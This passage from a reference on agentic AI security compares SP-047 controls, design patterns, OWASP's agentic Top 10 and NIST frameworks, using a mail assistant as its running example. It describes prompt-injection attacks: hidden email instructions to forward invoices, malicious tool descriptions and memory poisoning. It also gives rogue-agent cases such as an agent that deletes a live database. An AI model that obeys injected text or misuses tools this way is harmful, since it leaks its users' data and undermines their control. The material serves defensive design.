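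The links to NIST are also incomplete. The pattern ends with a list of 35 controls but explains only 25 of them in its eight areas. The other ten include both supply chain controls, even though the pattern includes a warning that agent libraries depend on hundreds of outside packages. Some of the pattern's references to OWASP's numbered risks are wrong.

The catalogue treats isolation as the most basic decision. Each agent session runs in a temporary container, a sealed-off software environment that the platform discards afterwards. The agent can reach only network addresses on an approved list, and it cannot run operating system commands unless its job requires them. If an attacker takes over one session, the container should keep them out of the other sessions' memory and files.

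Guardrails are checks on the agent's input, output and proposed actions, backed by network restrictions. Aurelius and Vitruvius claim that several layers of guardrails, tested by people trying to break them, ensure that injected text cannot redirect an agent. That claim is too strong given the poor record of filters against adaptive attackers. The network restrictions are more dependable because they still apply when an attack gets past the other checks. But a mail assistant must be able to reach the mail server, and a network rule cannot distinguish an ordinary reply from a leak.

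The retrieval area covers agents that search company documents. Software splits the documents into pieces, converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores these in a vector database. For each question, the database returns the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's. Without further checks, it could return board strategy papers to an agent helping a junior analyst. SP-047 therefore requires a filter based on what the agent is allowed to see. Most vector databases offer little access control, so developers usually have to build this filter themselves.

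The paper's guidance on the agent's lifecycle treats prompts, tool settings and model versions like program code, which someone must review before release. A small change to a prompt can alter which tools an agent picks, and the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. One successful test therefore proves little, so developers have to repeat each test many times. When an agent fails in use, the kill switch must stop it, revoke its access and preserve its state so that investigators can work out which emails it sent and which records it changed.

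According to Aurelius and Vitruvius, the business owner's most important duty is to decide which actions an agent may take alone, which it must report and which need approval. They argue that if the owner does not decide, the developer will, and will choose full autonomy because it is easier to build. They give no evidence for this, but it is plausible, and asking the owner to decide takes little effort.

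### Limiting what sub-agents can do

A planning agent often divides a job among sub-agents. Under SP-047, a sub-agent may hold at most the permissions of its parent, so an agent that can only read files cannot create one that can change them. If P(x) is the set of actions that agent x may take, the rule is:

P(sub-agent) ⊆ P(parent)

The same rule applies when a sub-agent creates further agents, so no agent in the chain can do anything that the top agent could not. Without this rule, an attacker who hijacked a weak agent could have it create a stronger one.

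Suppose the mail assistant can read the mailbox, search shared files and write to colleagues. It creates a sub-agent to find the latest invoices and lets it only search files. An instruction in a malicious file might make the sub-agent fetch the wrong documents, but the sub-agent cannot send them to anyone. SP-047 also requires that each agent have its own identity and receive only the information it needs, and that the platform log every delegation. An agent must not approve an action it proposed.

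The rule does not restrict the results that the sub-agent returns to its parent. The parent has more permissions and could follow an instruction hidden in those results. Aurelius and Vitruvius therefore require the same checks on messages between agents as on text from outside, and these checks again rely partly on filters.

Taken strictly, the rule requires a coordinating agent to hold every permission it delegates, an awkward consequence that the paper does not discuss. If the coordinator directs one sub-agent that reads payroll records and another that sends email, it must hold both permissions itself. It becomes the most powerful agent in the system, and it also reads what all the others produce. A designer could avoid this by separating the right to delegate a permission from the right to use it, but the software would then have to track both. Agent libraries currently handle delegation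 differently. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, is developing a common standard for agent identity and delegation.

### The tool registry

A tool registry is a central list of every tool that the company's agents may use. Each entry records the tool's name, description, owner, risk rating and approved uses, the kind of data it handles, and which agents may call it. For a new email tool, the process would look like this:

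1. The developer documents the tool and tests how it handles bad input, missing permissions and injected instructions.
2. The architect reviews its security, gives it a risk rating and decides which agents may use it.
3. The business owner decides whether agents may have access to the data involved.
4. When an agent calls the tool, the platform checks that this agent may use it, and the tool separately checks that the request is valid.
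5. The team tests any update before release, and reviews every quarter which agents still need access.

The tool's own check matters because a hijacked agent could claim permissions it doesn't have. The registry is also a convenient place to split up a tool that is too powerful. The company could register one tool for writing to colleagues and another for writing to anyone, and give the assistant only the first. Neither check will stop an attacker who sends a valid request through an approved tool.

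An attacker who controls a tool server can also put instructions that the user never sees in a tool's description, which the model reads to decide when to call the tool. A reviewer might catch this when the company first registers the tool. But the owner of a remote server can change the description later, so the platform would need to compare it with the approved version each time it connects.

A registry doesn't cover agents that staff run outside the official platform, so SP-047 recommends monitoring the company network for unexpected traffic to model providers.

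### Two kinds of circuit breaker

An agent stuck in a loop can make thousands of calls to outside services within minutes. SP-047 therefore requires a circuit breaker. The platform tracks each workflow's cost, running time, number of calls and error rate. If any of these passes its limit, the platform pauses the workflow and alerts an operator. The platform enforces these limits outside the model, so an injected instruction cannot override them.

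Alarms also cover less clear cases. An agent triggers an investigation if it uses three times its expected number of tokens, and a review if it contacts an unfamiliar address.

Choosing the limits is difficult. Aurelius and Vitruvius note that an agent that reasons at length can use 10 to 100 times more tokens than expected, so a limit low enough to stop an expensive loop would also interrupt legitimate work. Pausing can also leave a job half done, for example when an assistant has told only some of the staff that a meeting has moved. A circuit breaker offers little protection against theft, because forwarding a confidential invoice may take only one cheap call.

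*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) uses the name "circuit breaker" for a different design, which stops an agent from calling a model provider that keeps failing, so that it doesn't waste tokens. The paper's closest equivalent to the SP-047 circuit breaker is the token budget, which checks before each model call how many tokens the agent has left, and afterwards records how many it used. Two teams asked for a "circuit breaker" could therefore easily build different controls.

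### Asking people for approval

Much of this guidance relies on people to approve risky actions. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) warns that too much reliance on human intervention causes "control fatigue" and turns safeguards into "security theater". It also slows the agent down, which removes much of the benefit of using one. The coalition cites experience and gives no figures, but its warning is consistent with the problems Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found with user confirmation.

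The warning accompanied three principles for agents that are secure by design. People should govern agents and be accountable for what the agents do. Agents should have strict limits and fail in ways their designers planned, such as stopping or falling back to a few safe functions. The system should keep detailed records so that others can check what happened. The coalition recommends setting limits in advance and asking for approval only for high-risk or unusual actions.

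Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* addresses a different problem with approval. If the model decides when to ask a person, an attacker can persuade it not to ask. Microsoft recommends that programmers write the conditions for asking in code and that the surrounding software enforce them, even in the middle of a tool call.

If the mail assistant's software required approval for every message to an outsider, the model could not skip the check, but staff would soon approve requests without reading them. Requiring approval only for attachments sent to new addresses would mean far fewer requests, but it would miss confidential information in the body of a message, so the company would need another protection there.

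### Patterns and bundles of controls

Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems* is formatted as a pattern, with sections on context, solution, benefits and trade-offs, but its solution is a list of 17 controls. These fall into four groups: the model, the safety software, the application, and how the company presents the system to users. They range from filtering input to telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The trade-offs apply to the list as a whole, and include extra engineering work and slower high-risk tasks. The companion entry, *Reduce autonomous agentic AI system risk*, uses the same format to list controls under eight risks, such as data leakage and unmanaged agents.

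This is consistent with how Microsoft uses the word "pattern". Its *Explore actionable patterns and practices from the Secure Future Initiative (SFI)* describes the patterns as practical, repeatable guidance, which also describes a good checklist.

The difference matters when someone leaves out part of an entry. A design pattern combines parts to produce a result that none of them produces alone. Plan-then-execute, for example, is useless if the model can add tool calls after reading a stranger's email. Each control in a bundle does a separate job, so a company that skips one of Microsoft's 17 still benefits from most of the others. An engineer can test whether a pattern produces its intended result, but can only check which of a bundle's controls are in place and how well each one works.

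SP-047 is a bundle of controls, and Aurelius and Vitruvius say that a company with a single tool-using agent needs only some of them. A team building a platform needs a broad checklist like this one, because none of the six prompt-injection patterns covers tasks such as revoking an agent's keys when the agent is retired.

Yu's catalogue is closer to the older tradition of software patterns. It has 12 entries in four categories: security, reliability, observability and cost. Each entry gives a problem, a diagram of the goals that the solution helps or harms, code, and related patterns. The tool scope sandbox, for instance, checks every tool call against lists of permitted folders, commands and web domains. According to its entry, this improves security but reduces capability.

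Yu implements the patterns through aspect-oriented programming, in which a developer writes a check once and attaches it to many functions with a short label. To show why this might help, Yu examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent library of 200 files. ZeroClaw had three separate systems for limiting how often something can happen and three ways of checking that a file path is allowed. A developer who fixed a security flaw in one path check could easily miss the others.

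In a reconstruction of part of ZeroClaw, Yu replaced about 195 lines of rate-limiting code with eight labels. The labels rely on code from an existing software library, which is not included in that comparison. Yu measured how tidy the code was, but did not test the agent against attacks, either with or without the patterns. One of the patterns, the prompt guard, looks for known injection phrases, so it has the same weaknesses as other filters.

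Yu also recommends an order for the checks, starting with identity and tool scope and ending with audit logging. If the software follows this order strictly, a call that fails an early check never reaches the audit log. Refused calls can be the first sign of an attack, so developers would have to log them separately.

*Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) contains a larger catalogue, with 46 entries on agent architecture and governance in general. The paper defines a pattern as including its consequences, but its template has no field for consequences. Its example entry is ReAct, in which an agent alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. The entry lists the benefits of this loop but doesn't mention that a malicious result can influence the next action, which plan-then-execute is designed to prevent.

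| Entry | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SP-047 as a whole | Bundle of controls | A company can adopt some parts without the others |
| SP-047's sub-agent rule, tool registry and circuit breaker | Patterns in substance | Each describes a specific mechanism, but without a full account of its costs |
| Yu's tool scope sandbox and token budget | Patterns | Each has a problem, a solution, drawbacks and related patterns |
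| Coalition for Secure AI's three principles | Principles | They give a direction but no particular design |
| Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems* | Bundle of controls | It lists 17 safeguards with separate jobs |
| Microsoft's rule for human approval | Pattern in substance | It specifies which component decides, but not the costs |
| Milosevic and Rabhi's ReAct entry | General design pattern | It describes a design, but not its security costs |

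### Four systems and one name

Supporters of pattern catalogues argue that a shared name saves engineers from reinventing the same design. Munirathinam claims to have found an example in four systems that four research groups released between April and July 2026: ClawGuard, DualView, Prismata and Token-Flow Firewall. In Munirathinam's view, all four scan a tool's output before the model reads it, but the groups used no common name for this.

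Munirathinam calls the design a "Tool-Result Boundary Gate". Software intercepts whatever a tool returns, runs several detectors on it, then blocks it, flags it or marks it as quoted text. Munirathinam claims credit for the name and the written pattern, but not for the idea.

The four systems may have less in common than this suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, Munirathinam says ClawGuard checks the agent's outgoing tool calls against user-confirmed rules. DualView hides the original content from the model and shows it symbols instead. Prismata restricts what a web agent can do when it uses low-trust tools. Only Token-Flow Firewall, which inspects text as it passes between agents, clearly resembles a scanner. A scanner can miss attacks, and Munirathinam reports that 12.5% still succeeded against Token-Flow Firewall. Hiding the content, as DualView does, could in principle keep injected instructions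 from reaching the model at all.

Munirathinam also has a stake in the name, because the gate is a feature of the author's own software. The paper proposes two more patterns, and their only known use in this field is in that software. Neither would meet the Hillside Group's requirement of at least two examples from real systems.

ZeroClaw's three rate limiters are better evidence that engineers build the same thing repeatedly, but all three were in one codebase, where a shared component would have solved the problem without a published catalogue. The two meanings of "circuit breaker" make a stronger case for agreed definitions. Even with a catalogue, someone has to keep the entries consistent. Open Security Architecture's catalogue covered prompt injection more than once.

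## What does OWASP offer for agents, and how does it differ from a pattern catalogue?

OWASP is best known for its Top 10 lists, each naming ten kinds of security risk in one type of software. Its GenAI Security Project maintains one list for applications built on language models and another for agents. OWASP volunteers have also written a threat model, a builder's guide, a set of testable requirements and a model for judging how well a company governs its agents. In 2026 OWASP took over a draft technical standard that began outside the project. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the work on agents, admits that all this guidance puts a "cognitive tax" on busy teams (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

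### How OWASP makes a Top 10

OWASP released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work. OWASP (2025) credits over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies with contributing. An expert board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services then reviewed the list. Many of the companies that endorsed it sell products for securing agents, so they benefit if buyers treat these risks as urgent.

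*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, says that the entries respond to real incidents and are "not theoretical risks". But it names an example for only six of the ten, leaving out identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and misplaced human trust. Those four may be just as serious, but the announcement offers less evidence for them.

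Contributors to the 2026 edition of OWASP's list for language model applications tested their expert judgement against thousands of real incidents, according to OWASP (2026). Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, calls it the first edition to do so. Incident data is a useful check on opinion, although it is biased towards failures that someone noticed and reported.

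A Top 10 is mainly for raising awareness, and OWASP describes both lists that way on the page for its verification standard. A developer who has never considered that an attacker could tamper with an agent's memory learns to look for it. The list also gives security staff and managers common names for these problems. It cannot be used to certify that an agent is secure, because ten broad headings leave out a great deal.

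### The ten categories

The mechanisms and examples below come from Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides. The names are those of the published list.

| Category | How the harm happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text in the agent's input replaces the goal its user gave it | A hidden line in an email thread turns a request for a summary into an order to send out old attachments |
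| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, while staying within its permissions | An attacker tricks an agent that clears out old records into deleting current ones |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or borrows more authority than it should have | A powerful access token leaks to a minor agent, and an attacker gets that agent to delete a code repository |
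| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious or compromised tool, prompt, model or outside agent | A tool's output suggests further steps, and the agent carries them out |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | A web page tells the agent to download and run a script |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false information in the agent's memory, documents or current context | A planted "fact" distorts the agent's answers weeks later |
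| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages without checking who sent them or whether someone altered them | An attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description and intercepts instructions |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | A false alarm from one security agent leads others to shut down the network |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust the agent's confident output too much | A finance clerk approves a fraudulent payment because the agent claims to have checked it |
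| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | An agent invents a maintenance task and deletes a live database |

A single attack can fall under several of these categories. If a stranger's email makes the company's mail assistant forward invoices, the email has hijacked the agent's goal (ASI01) and the assistant has misused its send tool (ASI02). If the assistant had administrator access, the attack also involves privilege abuse (ASI03). Some categories describe a cause, such as a compromised supplier, and others describe a result, such as a failure that spreads.

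The number of categories a product covers is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks it stops. Microsoft (2026) describes its Agent Governance Toolkit as the first to address all ten risks with deterministic checks, which always give the same answer for the same input. Such checks suit tool permissions well but are less convincing against misplaced trust, because even if software requires the finance clerk's approval, the clerk may still believe a persuasive explanation.

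OWASP's general remedy in the agentic list is "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains this as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes beyond least privilege. For example, a company could limit its mail assistant's privileges by restricting it to internal addresses, and also limit its autonomy by having it draft messages for staff to send.

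### The list for language model applications

OWASP's older list covers any application built on a language model, including chatbots that only answer questions. OWASP published the latest edition, the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, on 3 August 2026. Prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The other seven are:

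- weak points in the supply chain
- poisoned data or models
- unbounded consumption
- false or misleading output
- exposure of hidden context
- flaws in vectors and embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text for searching
- unsafe handling of what the model produces

Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs. It was sixth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list. Bargury says expert judgement and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk.

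The agentic list grew largely out of one category, excessive agency. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain that OWASP had already covered this category but wanted to examine agent security in more depth. Several of the new categories, including tool misuse and privilege abuse, describe specific ways excessive agency causes harm. Others, such as goal hijack, are closely related to older entries, in this case prompt injection.

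A team building an agent still needs both lists. The agentic list has no separate category for unbounded consumption, the runaway use of computing resources that SP-047's circuit breaker is meant to stop. The 2026 edition maps the two lists to each other, so a team can start with either.

### From threat model to running software

A Top 10 lists common dangers but does not show where they arise in a particular system. OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) helps a team find them through threat modelling, in which the team examines its own design as an attacker would. The team asks what it is building, what can go wrong, what it will do about it, and whether it has done enough. OWASP supplies a reference diagram of an agent, with its models, tools, memory and data sources, on which the team can mark where untrusted content enters.

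This can expose problems that a check on each tool would miss. For example, an agent might fetch confidential data with one tool and then include it in a reply to someone who should not see it, even though each tool enforced its own rules.

The threat model and the agentic Top 10, published in the same month, treat supply chains differently. The threat model adds no separate supply-chain threat for agents because OWASP's list for language model applications already covers the subject, but the agentic Top 10 gives supply chains their own category. The threat model also contains a table of ten "agentic patterns", such as the planning agent and the reflective agent, but these are kinds of agent, not secure designs.

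The closest OWASP document to a pattern catalogue is *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published on 10 November 2026. The first version, from July 2025, was meant to complement the threat model with technical recommendations builders could apply directly. V2 covers secure architectures, identity and access, protection while the agent runs, the supply chain and testing, for both single agents and groups of agents. Its scope is roughly that of SP-047 and much wider than that of the six patterns against prompt injection. OWASP describes the contents as best practices and controls, so it seems to be a collection of safeguards more than a set of alternative designs.

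Teams can use OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) to check an agent after they have built it. The standard contains 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters, including one on agents and one on the Model Context Protocol. OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 is a minimum for every AI system, Level 2 suits most systems in real use, and Level 3 is for cases such as critical infrastructure. In the terms used earlier, AISVS is a control catalogue written specifically for AI.

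One OWASP requirement is that an agent's identity credentials change on a defined schedule. An auditor can check this in the configuration, and it limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. It does not stop malicious instructions in an email from causing the agent to misuse a valid credential. The team must also work out for itself how to replace credentials without interrupting the agent's work.

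The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which its creators donated to OWASP in 2026, addresses the running software. Under the standard, agent platforms provide hooks, which are points where outside software can step in, and companies write policies that this software enforces through the hooks. For example, before the mail assistant sends a message, the platform could pass the proposed call to a policy that allows only internal recipients. The same policy should work with different agent libraries, so a company would not have to rewrite it for each one.

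Microsoft explains why such a standard might be useful. General-purpose policy software can decide whether to allow a request, but it has no model of how an agent works or when to check it. Developers therefore scatter their checks across prompts, application code and filters. Microsoft's own proposal, the Agent Control Specification, is also abbreviated ACS.

The OWASP standard is still immature. Before the donation, the roadmap in *Agent Control Standard* listed version 0.1 as a public preview and deferred a working agent that can block or modify actions to version 3. Hooks only provide a place to enforce a policy, and someone still has to write a good one. A policy gate on its own gave weak results in the *INFUSE* tests, which is a reason for caution.

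### Matching governance to the agent

In June 2026 OWASP published its Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, which compares the kind of agent a company runs with how well the company governs it. Infosecurity Magazine lists six types of deployment:

- AT0: AI tools that staff use without approval
- AT1: an assistant built into a vendor's product
- AT2: an AI platform that uses the company's data but cannot run arbitrary code
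- AT3: an agent that staff assemble with little or no programming, and which acts on real company data
- AT4: an agent that writes and runs code
- AT5: a custom agent that the company built itself

It also lists four levels of governance:

- Level 0: the company does not recognise that agents bring distinct risks.
- Level 1: it runs pilot projects without defined limits on the agents' autonomy.
- Level 2: it has written policies, a named owner and human approval for high-impact decisions, but monitors only periodically.
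- Level 3: it monitors continuously, can pause agents, and has software enforce its policies.

Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* lists nine types and five levels instead. Infosecurity Magazine's article mentions multi-agent systems but doesn't include them in its six types, so its list is probably incomplete.

Suppose the company built its mail assistant itself, which makes it AT5, but its governance is at Level 1. Nobody has decided which messages the assistant may send on its own, and nobody monitors what it sends, so an attacker could use it to collect invoices for weeks. OWASP offers two ways to fix this mismatch. The company can add controls designed for agents, such as live monitoring and a way to stop the assistant immediately, or reduce the assistant's permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are enough.

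The second option is often cheaper, and a design pattern can help with it. The company might turn the assistant into an action-selector that finds and displays messages but never reads them. Managers can use the maturity model to see that the agent has too much freedom for their current oversight, but a designer still has to decide which freedom to remove.

The deployment types are only a rough guide to danger, because they are based largely on who built the agent and whether it runs code. A vendor's assistant may have access to the same mailbox as a custom one. EchoLeak, OWASP's example of goal hijacking, targeted Microsoft's Copilot, which companies buy ready-made.

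### One harm, many possible remedies

An OWASP category describes a kind of harm and lists a range of mitigations, while a design pattern specifies one way to arrange a system's components and describes its drawbacks. Goal hijacking shows the difference most clearly.

Sotiropoulos recommends several measures that could help against it, including prompt sanitisation, strict limits on tools, sandboxing and approval for each action. Sanitisation is meant to remove malicious text but will sometimes fail, and limits on tools still apply when it does. Approval for each action risks the control fatigue that the Coalition for Secure AI warns about. The slides leave out these drawbacks, which is understandable in a summary, but a team would need to know them before choosing.

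Plan-then-execute is one specific answer to part of the same problem. The designer knows its drawbacks in advance, which are that the plan is fixed and the message body is unprotected. A tester can plant instructions in a calendar invitation and check whether the agent makes a call outside its plan, which would mean the implementation has a bug. The claim that a design "addresses ASI01" is too vague to test this way.

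The broader wording has an advantage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* argues that the list should last because it describes agent behaviour, not particular implementations. Goal hijacking means the same thing for an email assistant as for an agent that clicks through websites, whereas Foerster and colleagues had to rework CaMeL's plans considerably for web agents.

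### The six patterns against the ten categories

The ratings below are this reference's own and do not come from OWASP or Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. They assume the developer has implemented the pattern correctly. "Removes" means text returned by a tool can no longer cause the harm, and "reduces" means the pattern blocks some of the ways it happens. Context-minimization is the exception because it mainly concerns hostile text in the user's own request.

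| Pattern | Removes | Reduces | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | ASI01, ASI02, ASI05 | ASI03, ASI04, ASI06, ASI08, ASI09, ASI10 | ASI07 |
| Plan-then-execute | None | ASI01, ASI02, ASI04, ASI05, ASI06 | ASI03, ASI07, ASI08, ASI09, ASI10 |
| Map-reduce | None | ASI01 to ASI06, ASI08, ASI09 | ASI07, ASI10 |
| Dual LLM | None | ASI01 to ASI06 | ASI07 to ASI10 |
| Code-then-execute | None | ASI01 to ASI06 | ASI07 to ASI10 |
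| Context-minimization | None | ASI01, ASI06 | ASI02 to ASI05, ASI07 to ASI10 |

Only the action-selector removes any category, because its model never reads what the tools return. It also gives up the most usefulness. Its rating for code execution holds only if the designer keeps actions that run arbitrary code off the list of allowed actions. Rogue behaviour is rated only as reduced, because a misaligned model can still choose the wrong action from the list.

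Most of the other ratings are "reduces", which covers very different amounts of protection. Plan-then-execute protects against tool misuse by securing the choice of calls, but not their content. Code-then-execute can do better if the software also tracks where each value came from. But it needs an interpreter to run the model's program, and the developer has to secure the interpreter too.

Five of the patterns limit the effect of instructions in a tool's output, but none of them helps against a supply chain attack in which the tool's own code or description is malicious. Similarly, if the model reads a poisoned memory before it writes its plan, the plan itself may serve the attacker. A dual LLM design can avoid this by letting only the quarantined model read stored text, but the assistant then benefits less from remembering its user's preferences.

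Map-reduce handles cascading failures and misplaced trust better than most patterns because each copy of the model answers only yes or no, which leaves little room for persuasive text from a malicious file. This advantage disappears if the designer lets the copies write free text.

None of the six patterns secures communication between agents, because none checks who sent a message. To secure it, Sotiropoulos recommends signed messages and mutual authentication, in which each agent proves its identity to the other. Signatures would stop an outsider from impersonating the company's database agent, but they would not have stopped the boundary laundering attack on CaMeL, where a genuine agent passed on a poisoned summary.

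## What does the NIST AI RMF ask for, and which NIST documents reach the design of an agent?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) starts from the organisation that runs the agent and whether anyone there has taken charge of the risk, whereas OWASP's lists start from the ways an agent can fail. NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023, more than two years before the six patterns against prompt injection appeared. NIST describes it as voluntary on its *AI Risk Management Framework* home page, and intends it for the design, development, use and evaluation of AI. Security is only a small part of it. "Secure and resilient" is one of the seven qualities of trustworthy AI that NIST lists, along with others such as privacy, fairness and reliability.

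### Four functions and one mail assistant

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) groups its advice under four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the culture around risk. Under Map, a team works out what a system is for, what it consists of and whom it could harm, and under Measure it tests for those harms and tracks them. Manage covers what the organisation does about the results, which can include not deploying the system.

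The functions divide into categories and then into 72 subcategories, each describing a result the organisation should achieve. The table shows how one subcategory from each function applies to the company's mail assistant.

| Function | Subcategory, in brief | Question about the assistant | What NIST leaves to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 3.2: policies define people's roles in overseeing AI systems | Who decides which messages it may send alone? | Which piece of software enforces that decision |
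| Map | 4.2: the organisation documents risk controls for each component, including bought-in ones | What limits apply to the model, the mail connector and the file search? | Whether the model that reads mail should also hold the send tool |
| Measure | 2.7: the organisation evaluates and documents security and resilience | How often does a hidden instruction make it send something? | What rate is acceptable, and how to lower it |
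| Manage | 2.4: someone has the means and the duty to override or switch off a misbehaving system | Who can stop it at night, and how fast? | How the switch works, and what happens to half-finished jobs |

The last column matters most for design, as Measure 2.7 shows. Suppose two companies each test their assistant with 1,000 emails containing hidden instructions to forward a file. The first company relies on a filter, and 40 of the emails succeed. The second uses plan-then-execute, and none succeed because the plan contains no forwarding step. Both companies have done what Measure 2.7 describes if they write up their results.

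NIST deliberately sets no limit on how much risk an organisation may accept, so the first company's managers could approve the assistant despite its 4% failure rate. That would probably be a mistake. If each attempt independently has a 4% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰).

But without Measure 2.7, the managers might never have seen the 4%. Nobody reviewed the permissions of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's procurement agent after deployment. The AI RMF is well suited to preventing this kind of failure, while no design pattern makes anyone responsible for repeating a review.

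NIST also publishes a Playbook with suggested actions for each subcategory. The actions are more concrete, but most are still things for an organisation to do, such as writing a policy or running a test.

### An unfinished revision and a change of name

NIST had not announced a revised AI RMF by late 2026, as far as its public pages show. In mid-2026 the framework's home page still carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised", and NIST's AI security bulletins from that autumn mention no replacement. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Removing them would not affect how a company secures an agent.

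NIST is also extending the framework through profiles, which apply it to particular settings. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water.

Some of the documents below can be found under two names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the text, which defines the new term the way the law already defined AI. An "SI agent" in a recent NIST document is therefore an AI agent. Documents issued before the order keep their old titles.

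### The Generative AI Profile and the attack taxonomy

The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which NIST released on 26 July 2024, was the first to apply the AI RMF to a particular technology. It covers 12 risks that generative models create or worsen, ranging from invented facts to help with making weapons, and suggests actions under the AI RMF's subcategories. Measure 2.7, for example, covers security evaluation only in general terms. The profile suggests a specific test for it, red-teaming, in which testers attack their own system, and lists prompt injection as one of the attacks to try.

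The profile is still mainly about what models produce. Three of the 12 risks clearly matter for agents: information security, the supply chain, and how people work with AI, including trusting it too much. None of the 12 is about an agent taking a harmful action through a tool, so a team would have to fit the deletion of a live database under one of the broader headings.

NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to design. It classifies attacks by the kind of model, the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, a stranger's email that makes the assistant forward invoices is an indirect prompt injection against a deployed system. The attacker's goal is to breach privacy, and they need control of something the model will read, which here requires only the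 ability to send an email.

The classification helps a team decide which attackers to plan for. A company that knows how little this attacker needs will spend some of its budget on defences other than protecting the training data.

Vassilev and colleagues consider the existing defences against indirect injection incomplete, and say designers may want to assume that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input. They suggest, among other things, using several models with different permissions, which is the idea behind the dual LLM pattern. This is about as close as the finished NIST documents come to recommending an architecture, but the suggestion is brief, and a designer would need a pattern catalogue to learn the drawbacks.

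The 2025 edition added material on agents and an index of attacks and mitigations. In slides about that edition, Vassilev explains that the index lets other documents and compliance-checking products refer to a specific attack. This is useful because two teams that both cite "prompt injection" may have different attacks in mind.

On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft successor, SP 2400-102, that focuses on attacks against agents and indexes them separately. NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December, so the categories may still change. Until then, the 2025 edition is safer to cite in a contract or policy.

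### The Cyber AI Profile

Many companies already organise their security work around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a set of outcomes for any organisation. One outcome, PR.AA-05, is that the organisation defines access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and applies least privilege. This applies to a mail assistant as much as to a payroll server.

The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) goes through these outcomes one by one and adds what is different about AI. Its three parts cover protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attackers who use AI. Open Security Architecture made a similar split between SP-027, SP-049 and SP-048. A company that already reports to its board on the Cybersecurity Framework can include the assistant in the same report, and its security team does not need a second process.

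Guidance often cites this profile, but it is still at an early stage. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* explains that those comments would feed into an "initial public draft", the usual first stage for a NIST report. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May 2026. The project page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

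### What an overlay would do to one control

SP 800-53 is NIST's control catalogue, with more than a thousand controls and enhancements in 20 families. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. NIST publishes three baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. An organisation tailors its baseline by adding or removing controls, setting the values that controls leave open, and explaining how the controls apply.

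An overlay is a set of controls tailored in advance for a class of systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements and supplemental guidance. With a good overlay, companies with similar agents would not each have to interpret SP 800-53 themselves.

AC-6, least privilege, shows how this could work. The wording in the right-hand column is an illustration and does not come from NIST.

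| Part of AC-6 | What SP 800-53 requires | Tailored to the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Base control | Users, and processes acting for them, get only the access that their assigned tasks need | It may read one employee's mailbox, search shared files and write to colleagues |
| AC-6(7), review of privileges | The organisation reviews chosen roles at a chosen interval and removes what they no longer need | Review every three months, and whenever the assistant gains a tool |
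| AC-6(8), privilege levels for code execution | Chosen software must not run with more privileges than the person running it | It cannot open a file that its employee could not open |
| Supplemental guidance | Explains how the control applies | A model that has read mail from outside the company cannot choose to send a message |

The base control already covers agents, since an agent is a process acting for a user, but its phrase about assigned tasks is hard to apply. An assistant needs to be able to write to anyone if its task is "help with email", but to no one if its task is "summarise this thread". Someone has to decide which of these counts as the task, and an overlay is a sensible place to do that.

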